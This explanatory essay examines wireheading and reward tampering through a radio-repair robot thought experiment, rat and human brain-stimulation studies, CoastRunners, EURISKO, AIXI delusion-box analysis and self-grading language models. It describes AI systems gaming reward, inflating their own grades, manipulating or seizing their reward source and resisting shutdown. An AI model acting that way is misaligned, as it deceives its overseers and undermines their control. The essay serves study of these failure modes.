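# The button-pressing failure mode: when a capable learner can get all its reward from one trivial action

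## What is the button scenario?

The button scenario is a thought experiment about machines that learn from reward. A learning system receives a number, its reward, after each action, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that raised the number. The system can also reach a button that raises the number directly. It might then press the button forever and learn nothing else, even if it could have learned much more. Writers on artificial intelligence usually call this *wireheading*, a word that goes back to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves.

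In a simple example of the button scenario, a workshop owner has built a robot to repair radios. The robot has cameras, two hands, a bench of broken radios and a learning program that could master the trade. There is also a button on the wall that gives the robot one unit of reward per press. The robot won't necessarily abandon repairs to press the button, though the story makes that sound inevitable. The outcome depends on what else earns reward, how the robot learns and who controls the button, and people who argue about the scenario often make different assumptions about these conditions.

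### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which the learner, called the *agent*, receives scores instead of being shown the right answers. At each time step, the agent observes something, takes an *action* (such as turning a screw or pressing the button) and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. The *reward channel* is the path by which the reward reaches the agent, made up here of the button, the wire behind it and the software that reads the wire.

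Designers also use the reward as their *goal specification*, the formal statement of what the system should achieve. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the hypothesis behind this practice, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a running total of reward, and notes that whether it is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Problems start when the reward does not match the designers' purpose. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the system actually receives. The workshop owner wants working radios, but the robot receives only the units that come down the wire.

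A policy that looked one step ahead would never pick up a screwdriver, because opening a radio pays nothing until the radio works. Reinforcement learners therefore usually aim at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from now on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, as *Reinforcement Learning* works out, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps off counts for 0.86 and one that lies 17 steps off for 0.84. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

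Suppose a repair takes twenty steps and gives a reward of 30 units on the last one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the repair is worth 24.8 units at the start, and twenty button presses in the same time are worth 18.2. With γ = 0.9, the repair is worth 4.1 units and the presses 8.8. The robot's best policy therefore depends on the discount factor its designers choose: repairing is better at 0.99, and pressing the button is better at 0.9.

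The robot does not start out with these figures; it has to estimate them. In one common family of methods it keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and nudges that estimate after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward received − old estimate)

Here η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, the estimate for pressing rises from 0 to 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three, approaching 1. The full rule also adds the discounted value of the situation the action leads to. This extra term can spread the reward for a repair back to earlier actions, as far as the first turn of the screwdriver, but only after the robot has finished a repair.

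Two difficulties follow, *exploration* and *credit assignment*. Exploration means trying actions other than the one that now looks best, to learn what they yield. A simple method is to take a random action one step in ten, say, and the best-looking action otherwise. A learner may know one good policy while many better ones remain untried, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions or events deserve reinforcement for a reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a problem of delayed feedback. If a radio starts working after twenty steps of unscrewing, testing and soldering, for example, it is unclear which steps mattered. Pressing the button involves no such delay, because the reward follows at once.

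### Three workshops

With a *bare button*, pressing is the whole task. There are radios on the workshop bench, but the robot gets no reward for mending them. A robot that presses all day has solved the problem its owner set, so it has not malfunctioned, and any disappointment is the fault of the goal specification. The claim that the robot's capability stays hidden is also strongest here, because none of the reward depends on doing anything difficult.

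Engineers can build a reward button by accident. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) give a short proof that an always-available action with the highest possible reward is better for the learner than any action with a lower reward. They also trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward, so the task itself earned nothing and the model could always give itself a perfect grade. On one-sentence news summaries, the reward of Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, the same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B, kept an accuracy of 0.75 at arithmetic while it inflated its grades, so a model can press the button and still do the task well, at least when pressing takes no time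 away from the task.

A *shortcut button* gives reward in a setting where the agent can also earn reward by working. For example, the robot earns 30 units for each radio, and the button, which the owner perhaps installed to test the wiring, still gives 1. The prediction that the robot will press for ever can come true for different reasons. One is that pressing may earn more than working. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent overwrite every later reward with the largest number the program can safely handle. That number is roughly 10¹⁶, far more than any legitimate route through the grid can earn.

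A learner may also fail to learn the work even when the work gives more reward than the button. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a small key-and-door game an extra action that filled their own satisfaction signal. With that action available, 2 of 80 training runs learned to solve the game, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, solving the game was worth more than anything an agent could get by not solving it. The failed agents' choices stayed close to random rather than settling into steady pressing. Increasing the reward for a repair cures a robot that presses because pressing gives more reward, but it cannot help a robot that has never finished a repair and so has never received that reward.

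A *held button* is one that the owner holds and presses when a radio works. The robot's unit of reward depends on that decision, so it has to obey, persuade or bypass the owner. The essay *Reward button alignment* applies this arrangement to a hypothetical advanced agent with a *world model*, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions. After the agent has seen a few presses, credit assignment will attribute the reward to the sight of the press, since that event so reliably comes just before it. The owner can then trade presses for work. In the essay's example, the owner gives the agent $100,000 of seed capital and promises a press if it turns the money into a billion without breaking the law. The bargain holds until manipulating the owner or seizing the button becomes easier than doing the work.

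Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, put the incentive more generally: a highly capable reinforcement learner has reason to gain power of any kind, including power over people, so that it can intervene in how its reward is provided. This argument is theoretical, and the essay relies heavily on an analogy with addictive drugs, but both works describe an active and resourceful machine. Warnings about takeover apply to the held button, or to a shortcut button that somebody might disconnect. They fit badly with a robot that never learns anything except pressing, and anyone who combines the two needs to explain how the robot learned to seize anything. *Reward button alignment* offers an explanation in which the agent learns about the world first and the button is introduced afterwards.

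### Gaming the score and tampering with the channel

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent acts on its own reward channel instead of doing the task. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes it as shortcutting the reward sensor. Everitt and colleagues prefer the term "reward tampering" and do not apply it to merely gaming a reward function.

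Most people would take the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, but its score comes from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as a reward, assuming it would reflect the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

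Later retellings change a detail. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward given on the way to a final goal, which shifted the best policy from racing to circling. In the original report, the targets were the game's own scoring system, and nobody had added a reward. In both versions, the boat hit real targets and the game counted them correctly, so the boat did not tamper with its reward channel. It also had to learn to steer and time its turns, which is much harder than pressing a button.

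EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed from 1976 onwards, searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields such as mathematics and chip design. It was not a reinforcement learner, but it gave each concept and heuristic a "Worth" between 0 and 1000 according to how useful it had been. Other things being equal, it gave priority to rules of higher Worth. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes H59, one of the first rules the program wrote, whose Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat's group could not see at first why the rule was so good, but then found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the discoverers.

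H59 corrupted the record used to calculate its rating but left the rating formula unchanged. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is closest to tampering with the reward function's input. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the rule represented a high rating as a goal. A program that writes many rules and favours the highly rated ones will favour a rule like H59 however it arose.

EURISKO also exploited a set of rules without altering any record. With Lenat's help, it designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that required 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. Whether a trick like this counts as hacking depends on whose intentions it is judged against. It was a success for Lenat, who wanted to win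 the tournament, but the organisers were chagrined and changed the rules.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a design in which agents do not control their reward signals. The responses to the two cases fit this argument. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or transferring a common-sense idea of the goal from similar games. Lenat found tricks like H59's particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

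In the workshop, pressing a bare button is exactly what the reward specifies, even if the owner hoped for repaired radios. Pressing a shortcut button is wireheading, because it triggers the reward channel directly and bypasses the work at the bench. When the owner holds the button, the learner is meant to repair radios in exchange for presses. Forcing the owner to press it is also wireheading, because the owner is part of the reward channel.

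### The argument in five steps

The pessimistic prediction, that a capable robot will press for ever and do nothing else, packs several claims together:

1. Pressing is the best policy. No other behaviour open to the robot brings a higher return.
2. The learner finds it. Exploration leads the robot to the button, and credit assignment ties the reward to the press.
3. The learner stays with it. Exploration dies away, or turns up nothing that changes the policy.
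4. Nothing else is necessary to keep the reward coming. The button does not wear out, the power stays on, and nobody comes to take the button away.
5. So the learner's capability never shows. The robot's *range of behaviour*, the variety of things it has learned to do competently, stays at one movement, although its design could have learned a trade.

Pressing a bare button is the best policy by construction, but whether pressing a shortcut button is best depends on how the rewards add up, as with the 30-unit radio. Metoyer's agents failed at their task even though abandoning it was not the best policy. The claim that pressing alone keeps the reward coming is the easiest to overlook. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental goal* as an event that the agent can cause and that increases its observed reward. If the owner might switch the robot off and the robot can lock the door, then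 locking the door meets both conditions. A robot that acted on that goal would have to learn about locks, power supplies and the owner's habits, and its behaviour would no longer be a single movement.

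## Did rats and people with a reward button stop doing everything else?

Rats that could press a lever to stimulate an electrode in their brains did not always stop doing everything else. In one well-known experimental design, some rats starved. In another, rats with the same kind of lever ate and slept, then went back to pressing. In the popular version of these experiments, the rat presses the lever for pleasure until it dies. If that were the usual outcome, it would be good evidence for the button scenario, since a rat can learn more than one movement.

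### The first rats

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident at McGill University. In a 1956 article that HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces, Olds describes an electrode that missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. The experimenters gave the rat's brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a box, and the rat kept going back there. They soon found they could steer it almost anywhere in the box by giving a small shock for each step in the right direction.

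In an experiment published in 1954, Olds and Milner implanted electrodes at various brain sites in 15 rats and let each rat switch on the current by pressing a lever. The lever gave no other reward. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a test consisted of three hours with the current available and 30 minutes without it. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that the four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, responded 75 to 92 percent of the time when the current was available and 6 to 21 percent when it was not. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves, responded only 6 percent of the time when the current was available.

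Olds and Milner calculated these percentages by dividing the session into 30-second intervals and counting those with at least one response, so a rat pressing twice a minute could score 100 percent. In Olds's article, the first rat to work a lever took two to five minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. After the current came back, one shock delivered without a press started it pressing again. The rat was not stuck repeating a movement, since it stopped soon after pressing no longer delivered current.

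Olds and Milner called the reward's control over rats with electrodes in the septal area "extreme", possibly greater than that of any reward used in earlier animal experiments. But the sessions lasted only three hours, too short to show whether a rat would permanently give up food or sleep.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes longer tests that followed. When the pedal delivered no current, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal did deliver current, the rate depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and other drives, often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. With electrodes at some sites near the front of the brain, rats pressed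 about 200 times an hour.

How long rats kept pressing also depended on where the electrode was. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. In tests of 24 or 48 hours, such rats generally kept going for as long as they physically could. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or 24. Olds took this slowing down as a sign of genuine satiation, which he did not see in the hypothalamic rats.

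Rats also learned harder tasks than pressing for the same stimulation. Olds placed the pedal at the end of a maze and found that hungry rats learned the route almost as fast for brain stimulation as other hungry rats did for food. The stimulated rats' first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next few stimulations, and they tolerated more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate to reach a meal. A strong, direct reward therefore did not limit these animals to one movement, although they did nothing but press when the reward required nothing more.

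### Food, hunger and hours of access

Olds's 1956 article describes an experiment that offered a hungry rat both brain stimulation and food. The experimenters kept the rat from food for 24 hours, then put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never reaching the food. This shows that the rat preferred stimulation at that moment, but not what it would have done over a week.

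In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy ran a longer test in which rats could press for food or brain stimulation, but only during a short session each day. Some spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved. This experiment comes closest to the popular story, but the short sessions contributed greatly to the starvation because rats that missed food during a session could not eat later that day.

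A year earlier, Valenstein and Beer gave rats continuous access to both stimulation and food. These rats pressed the lever a great deal, but they also slept and ate enough not to starve. A rat with access all day can leave the lever when it gets hungry enough and lose very little, since the lever will still work after the meal. The two experiments are compatible because stimulation was a powerful reward in both, but only the short session made a rat choose between the lever and its food for the day.

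Rodents and monkeys with unlimited access to stimulant drugs have taken them to the point of severe weight loss and death. But stimulants also suppress appetite and are toxic, so the animals' drive to press the lever doesn't fully explain these deaths.

Hunger did not always draw rats away from the lever, either. Olds tested the same rats hungry and full, and at some electrode sites they pressed faster when hungry. At a current of 10 microamperes, one rat averaged 200 percent more presses when hungry, although the difference vanished at other current levels. Sex hormones had a similar effect elsewhere in the brain. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain, pressed for a weak current when its testosterone was high, but would not press even for a much stronger current when its testosterone was low.

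### Two patients

The evidence from people comes from a few patients, all of them ill, and it needs more caution than it usually gets. Around 1970, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, experimented on a 24-year-old man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and depression. Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation from homosexual to heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

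Heath gave B-19 a button connected to electrodes in his brain. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He reported pleasure and warmth, and protested each time somebody took the unit away. In the busiest session he pressed the button about once every seven seconds, a little slower than Olds's first rat. Because he had the button only for limited periods, we can't tell what he would have neglected for it. Elliot Valenstein, the neuropsychologist who had run the continuous-access experiment with Beer, later accused Heath of working without proper controls and of seeing what he wanted to see in the data.

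Heath reported in 1963, in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In his group's early single-lever work, one man kept pressing at the same rate after the researchers turned off the current, for as many as 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. He had gone seven hours without food and kept glancing at a tray of it, and he said later that he knew he could have stopped to eat. Olds's rat stopped after about seven unrewarded presses. The man seems to have been doing what he thought the researchers wanted, so a high press count in a human patient is weak evidence of a strong reward.

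*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports a case that is harder to dismiss. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station for sensation. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst times she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She often tampered with the device to increase the current. Sometimes she begged for her access to be limited, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. Over two years she became almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

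She came closer than B-19 to giving up everything else for the button, but hers is a single case, and the current had effects besides reward. Portenoy and colleagues found that during stimulation she developed weakness and loss of feeling on her left side and her verbal abilities deteriorated, so some of her inactivity may have been a direct effect of the current. Pleasure also seems a poor explanation for her persistence. *The Erotic Button*, an essay on the case, quotes Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist who studies motivation, as saying there was a "massive explanatory gap" between an experience that was not very pleasant and her intense desire to repeat it.

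Brain stimulation can also make people pursue things other than the stimulator. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* discusses a woman with Parkinson's disease who received stimulation in another part of the brain, together with medication. In the first weeks she was euphoric and in love with two neurologists, and she later developed a persistent shopping addiction. Because an electrode can change what a person wants, it is only a loose model for a wire that adds one unit to a machine's reward.

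### When rats had something else to choose

Most laboratory studies of addiction give an animal a single lever to press or leave alone. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine and the other delivered water sweetened with saccharin, and choosing one reward meant going without the other. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, a 2019 review, reports that 94 percent of the rats preferred the sweet water. The rats had sampled both rewards several times, and the preference lasted over 15 days of training.

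Lenoir and colleagues found the same preference at higher doses, and in rats whose cocaine intake had already escalated, which is a hallmark of addiction. This suggests that neither a low dose nor a lack of addiction explains the result. Several rats strongly preferred the cocaine lever at first and later switched, which is some evidence against the idea that an animal that has found an intense reward stays with it whatever else becomes available.

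Most rats preferred sweet water to cocaine, but only up to a measurable point. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers kept cocaine at two lever responses per dose and gradually raised the number required for sweet water, up to 16 times as many, until the rats switched to cocaine.

Company also drew rats away from drugs. In 2018 Venniro, Shaham and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and another rat. According to *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse*, the rats first lived in pairs, and one of each pair later worked the levers while the other served as the social partner. Later work by Venniro's group on cocaine gave an even more one-sided result than the saccharin study. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, all the rats chose the partner every time, unless the experimenters delayed the meeting significantly or paired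 it with punishment. The effect of delay fits the discounting in the workshop example.

A 2026 study, *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, identified neurons that were active while rats interacted with young rats. When the rats could activate those neurons artificially, they stimulated themselves, as rats did in the older electrode work. Social contact and a reward lever can evidently act on some of the same neural machinery.

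The choice experiments suggest that an animal's persistent lever-pressing in an otherwise empty box is poor evidence of what it would do with a good alternative. They don't show that an animal would choose sugar or company over an electrode in the hypothalamus. Cocaine and brain stimulation are different rewards, and the hungry rat on the T-shaped platform passed up food for the current. The experiments are also relevant to the drug analogy in *Reward button alignment*, since most of Lenoir's rats gave up cocaine for sweet water.

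### What the robot lacks

The workshop robot resembles these rats in only some respects. Its owner controls its access to the button and could allow one hour a day or all twenty-four. But longer hours helped Valenstein and Beer's rats because they grew hungry and tired while pressing and eventually left the lever. A robot with a single reward has no competing drive like hunger or tiredness. Unless its designers arrange otherwise, the thousandth press adds as much to its reward as the first, and a low battery matters to it only if it affects the reward. Portenoy's patient asked other people to limit her access, presumably because she still cared about something besides the stimulation, but a robot trained on the button alone has no other concern that could prompt such a request.

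A robot with a bare button has no alternative to pressing it, much like a rat alone with a lever. If the button is a shortcut and repairs also earn reward, the robot's choice looks more like the one between cocaine and sweet water. But Lenoir's rats had tasted the sweet water several times before they settled on it, and a taste took only a little lever-pressing, far less effort than the robot would need to finish its first repair.

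## When is pressing for ever the best policy?

Pressing for ever is the workshop robot's best policy when the reward for a repair is too small for the time the repair takes. Experimenters had to find the rats' switching point by trial, making sweet water harder to get until the animals chose cocaine instead. For the robot, a short calculation gives the switching point, using the reward for a repair, the number of steps a repair takes and the discount factor.

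### What a repair has to pay

Suppose the button pays 1 unit per press and never wears out, and the robot can press once per step. A robot that presses for ever collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which comes to 100 units when γ = 0.99. Suppose also that a repair takes k steps and pays R units on the last of them, and that the bench never runs out of broken radios. The first payment comes after a delay of k − 1 steps and each later one k steps after the last, so a robot that does nothing but repairs collects

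Rγ^(k−1) + Rγ^(2k−1) + … = Rγ^(k−1)/(1 − γ^k).

Repairing is the better policy when this sum is larger than 1/(1 − γ), that is, when

R > (1 − γ^k) / ((1 − γ)γ^(k−1)).

With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the right-hand side is about 10.5. If each repair earns 10 units, repairing for ever gives a discounted total of 95.5, less than the 100 from pressing. If each repair earns 11, the total is 105. Alternating between pressing and repairing can't beat the better of the two, because the robot faces the same choice after every press and every finished repair.

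The right-hand side also equals 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(k−1), which is easier to interpret. A ten-step repair costs the robot ten presses, and it has to make up for them with interest, because the presses would have paid sooner. At γ = 0.99 the interest comes to only half a unit. For longer jobs or a less patient robot, it soon becomes most of the price:

| Steps per repair | Repairing wins above (γ = 0.9) | Repairing wins above (γ = 0.99) | Repairing wins above (γ = 0.999) |
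|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 65.0 | 22.0 | 20.2 |
| 100 | about 339,000 | 171 | 105 |

The robot's capability affects this calculation only through k, so skills that don't speed up repairs make no difference. If a repair pays 15 units and γ is 0.99, a robot that needs 20 steps should press, and one that needs 10 should repair. A repair takes at least one step, so if it pays 1 unit or less, no robot gains by leaving the button. With a bare button, a repair pays nothing.

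The formula applies to a robot that already knows how to repair radios. If it must first practise for L steps without reward, the reward it needs per repair is 1/γ^L times as large. For ten-step repairs at γ = 0.99, 100 steps of practice raise the threshold from 10.5 to 28.6, and 500 steps raise it to about 1,600. A robot could therefore be able to master radio repair, know exactly how much reward it would bring, and still do best by never learning it.

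If the bench holds only five radios, and each takes 20 steps to mend and gives a reward of 30 units, the best policy at γ = 0.99 is to mend all five and then press for ever. The threshold for each radio is the same as before, but the pressing starts after 100 steps of skilled work.

The button's rules matter as much as the reward for repairs. Suppose the button gives a reward only for the first press in each *episode*, a stretch of activity after which everything resets, and that the episode is long enough to treat as endless. Let a repair take 10 steps and give 5 units, well below the threshold of 10.5. With the ordinary button, the robot should press for ever. With the once-only button, it should press once and then repair radios. That is worth 48.3 units, compared with 47.8 for repairs alone and 1 for the press alone. The game in Metoyer's experiment was similar. Its satisfaction signal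 could give at most 0.75 units per episode, and the best routes Metoyer found included one or two presses and still solved the game.

### A button that pays the maximum

In one important case, patience makes no difference. Africa and Ting assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that some action, available in every situation, always brings an expected reward of 1. They also assume that no action aimed at the task brings more than a limit, r_task, which is below 1.

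Choosing the maximal action for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better, because no step gives a reward above 1. An agent that chooses a task action instead gets at most r_task on that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) from all later steps, so its return falls short of the maximum by at least 1 − r_task, whatever the discount factor. If the best task action gives a reward of 0.8, for example, each use of it lowers the return from that step onward by at least 0.2.

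The 30-unit repair is consistent with this result, because the button there gives less than the maximum reward. If rewards are rescaled so that the highest is 1, the last step of the repair earns 1 and each press earns one-thirtieth. The best policy therefore depends heavily on what kind of access the robot has to its reward. If a wire delivers one unit per press, a designer can offer a larger reward for the repair. But a robot that can write to the memory location where its reward is stored can enter the highest number the software allows, and no actual repair can earn more than that.

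General arguments for the pessimistic prediction usually assume this kind of access. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes tampering as "uniquely rational" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. On this account, a simple learner may just associate high reward with doing what people want, while a smarter one understands that the reward is a value in memory that it could change. If the change gives the maximum reward and lasts, Africa and Ting's proof supports the conclusion. If the tampering gives a modest reward or somebody soon reverses it, the robot has to weigh it against repairs, as before.

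### AIXI and the delusion box

To examine whether a really intelligent agent would see through such a trick, theorists use AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about its surroundings. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a 10-bit program begins with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that its observations contradict and picks the action with the highest expected return, averaged over the programs that remain.

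*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so people can only approximate it. It is useful here because a lack of intelligence cannot explain its behaviour. However, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, so it cannot represent every intelligent agent.

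In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what agents patterned on AIXI would do with a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations before they reach it. At each step the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program to run on whatever comes back from the world. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ mainly in what they try to maximise, using informal arguments and giving proofs where they could.

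The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observations, and it programs the box to report 1 every time. Ring and Orseau work out how confident an agent that is unsure whether the box exists must be before it uses it. Let p be the agent's probability that there is a box and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Trying the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Leaving it alone gives at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the world gives full reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is two-thirds when the expected reward is 0.5 and about 91 percent when it is 0.9, and it approaches certainty as the expected reward approaches 1.

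The goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and that utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose its goal is to hear music from a mended radio. If repairing the radio takes 20 steps and the box could supply the music in one, the agent will use the box as soon as it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 524,288. The agent is vulnerable even though it has a goal rather than a reward, because it judges success by what it observes. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent that values the state of the world itself has no incentive to use the box.

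The prediction-seeking agent earns a unit whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated, which leads to mistakes, so the agent programs the box to produce predictable observations and never observes the real world again.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, though it might still use it now and then. It tries to rule out as much of the total weight of the hypotheses still consistent with its observations as it can. If it programs the box to show a row of zeros, every hypothesis that includes a box predicts those zeros, so seeing them rules out none of these hypotheses. Observations from the real world can rule some of them out, so the agent loses a chance to learn each time it blocks those observations.

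For this reason, Ring and Orseau considered the knowledge-seeking agent the most promising of the four. In the workshop, though, it would take a radio apart to see how it works and have no reason to put it back together. Knowledge-seeking agents can also get stuck on trivial things. *AIXIjs* includes a maze in which the only random element is a tile that gives a reward three times in four. Two agents that seek unpredictable observations stayed on that tile once they found it, and on average they explored only about two-thirds of the maze. A third agent, which valued only observations expected to change its beliefs, did not get stuck there.

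The demonstration of wireheading in *AIXIjs* uses a reward-seeking agent that plans six steps ahead. At first it explores the maze normally, looking for the tile that dispenses reward. As soon as the self-modification tile comes within six steps, it abandons the search and goes straight there. The tile's enormous payoff guarantees this result, so the demonstration illustrates the argument more than it tests it. Once the agent has modified itself, every observation carries the maximum reward whatever it does, so it has no reason either to do anything useful or to avoid it.

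The same is true of the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box. It can program the box with one half of its action and use the other half to act freely in the world. It can also leave the rest of its observations intact. Pressing and doing nothing else is then one of many equally good policies, and repairing radios while the box runs is another. The workshop robot is different because it has to leave the bench to press.

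### Language models that grade themselves

In Africa and Ting's experiments, language models could press the button and work at the same time. Each action consisted of an answer and the model's own grade for it, so giving itself full marks did not stop a model from answering correctly.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. They used three training set-ups for each task. In *Control*, the model answered and was rewarded according to an external measure of correctness. In *Honest*, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In *Selfgrade*, the model's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade set the reward, so a difference between their results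 shows the effect of letting the model control its reward.

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training rule compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones. If the reward was above average, the rule made both the answer and the grade more likely. Under Selfgrade, the rule therefore reinforced a wrong answer followed by a high grade as much as a right one. Once a model gave itself full marks every time, its reward was no longer above the average, so training had almost nothing left to strengthen and the answers could stay as bad as they were.

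Results varied by task. Llama wrote poor summaries even with an outside grader, so letting it grade itself lowered its accuracy by only about 0.15. Mistral still did well at arithmetic when it graded itself. On film reviews, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20, a much smaller gap than on summaries. Africa and Ting attribute this pattern to ambiguity, since it is harder to say whether a summary is correct than whether a sum is.

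Two versions of the paper report different gaps between grades and accuracy. In one, the gap is 0.41 for summaries under Selfgrade and between −0.02 and 0.03 under Honest. In the other, it is 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The difference between the set-ups is about 0.4 in both versions, which supports the claim that control of the reward inflates grades. But only the first version's figures support the stronger claim that a model grades itself accurately when the grade doesn't affect its reward. In the second version, more than half of the inflation on summaries was present without any incentive.

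The paper also reports that Llama inflated its grades earlier and more strongly than Mistral, and treats this as evidence that the problem grows with scale. The evidence is weak, because the two models are close in size (8 billion and 7 billion parameters), come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

Self-grading can teach a model its task for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics problems without showing it any correct answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as it did for a model trained with the correct answers.

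They then let the training run much longer, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to write solutions that hardly engaged with the problem, repeating the final answer or insisting that it was "the only logical conclusion". Because the model could not simply write down a grade, it had to find text that would make its own evaluation favourable. This is closer to persuading someone who holds the button than to pressing an unguarded one. Adding three other models as judges did not prevent the collapse, but giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the problems prevented most of it.

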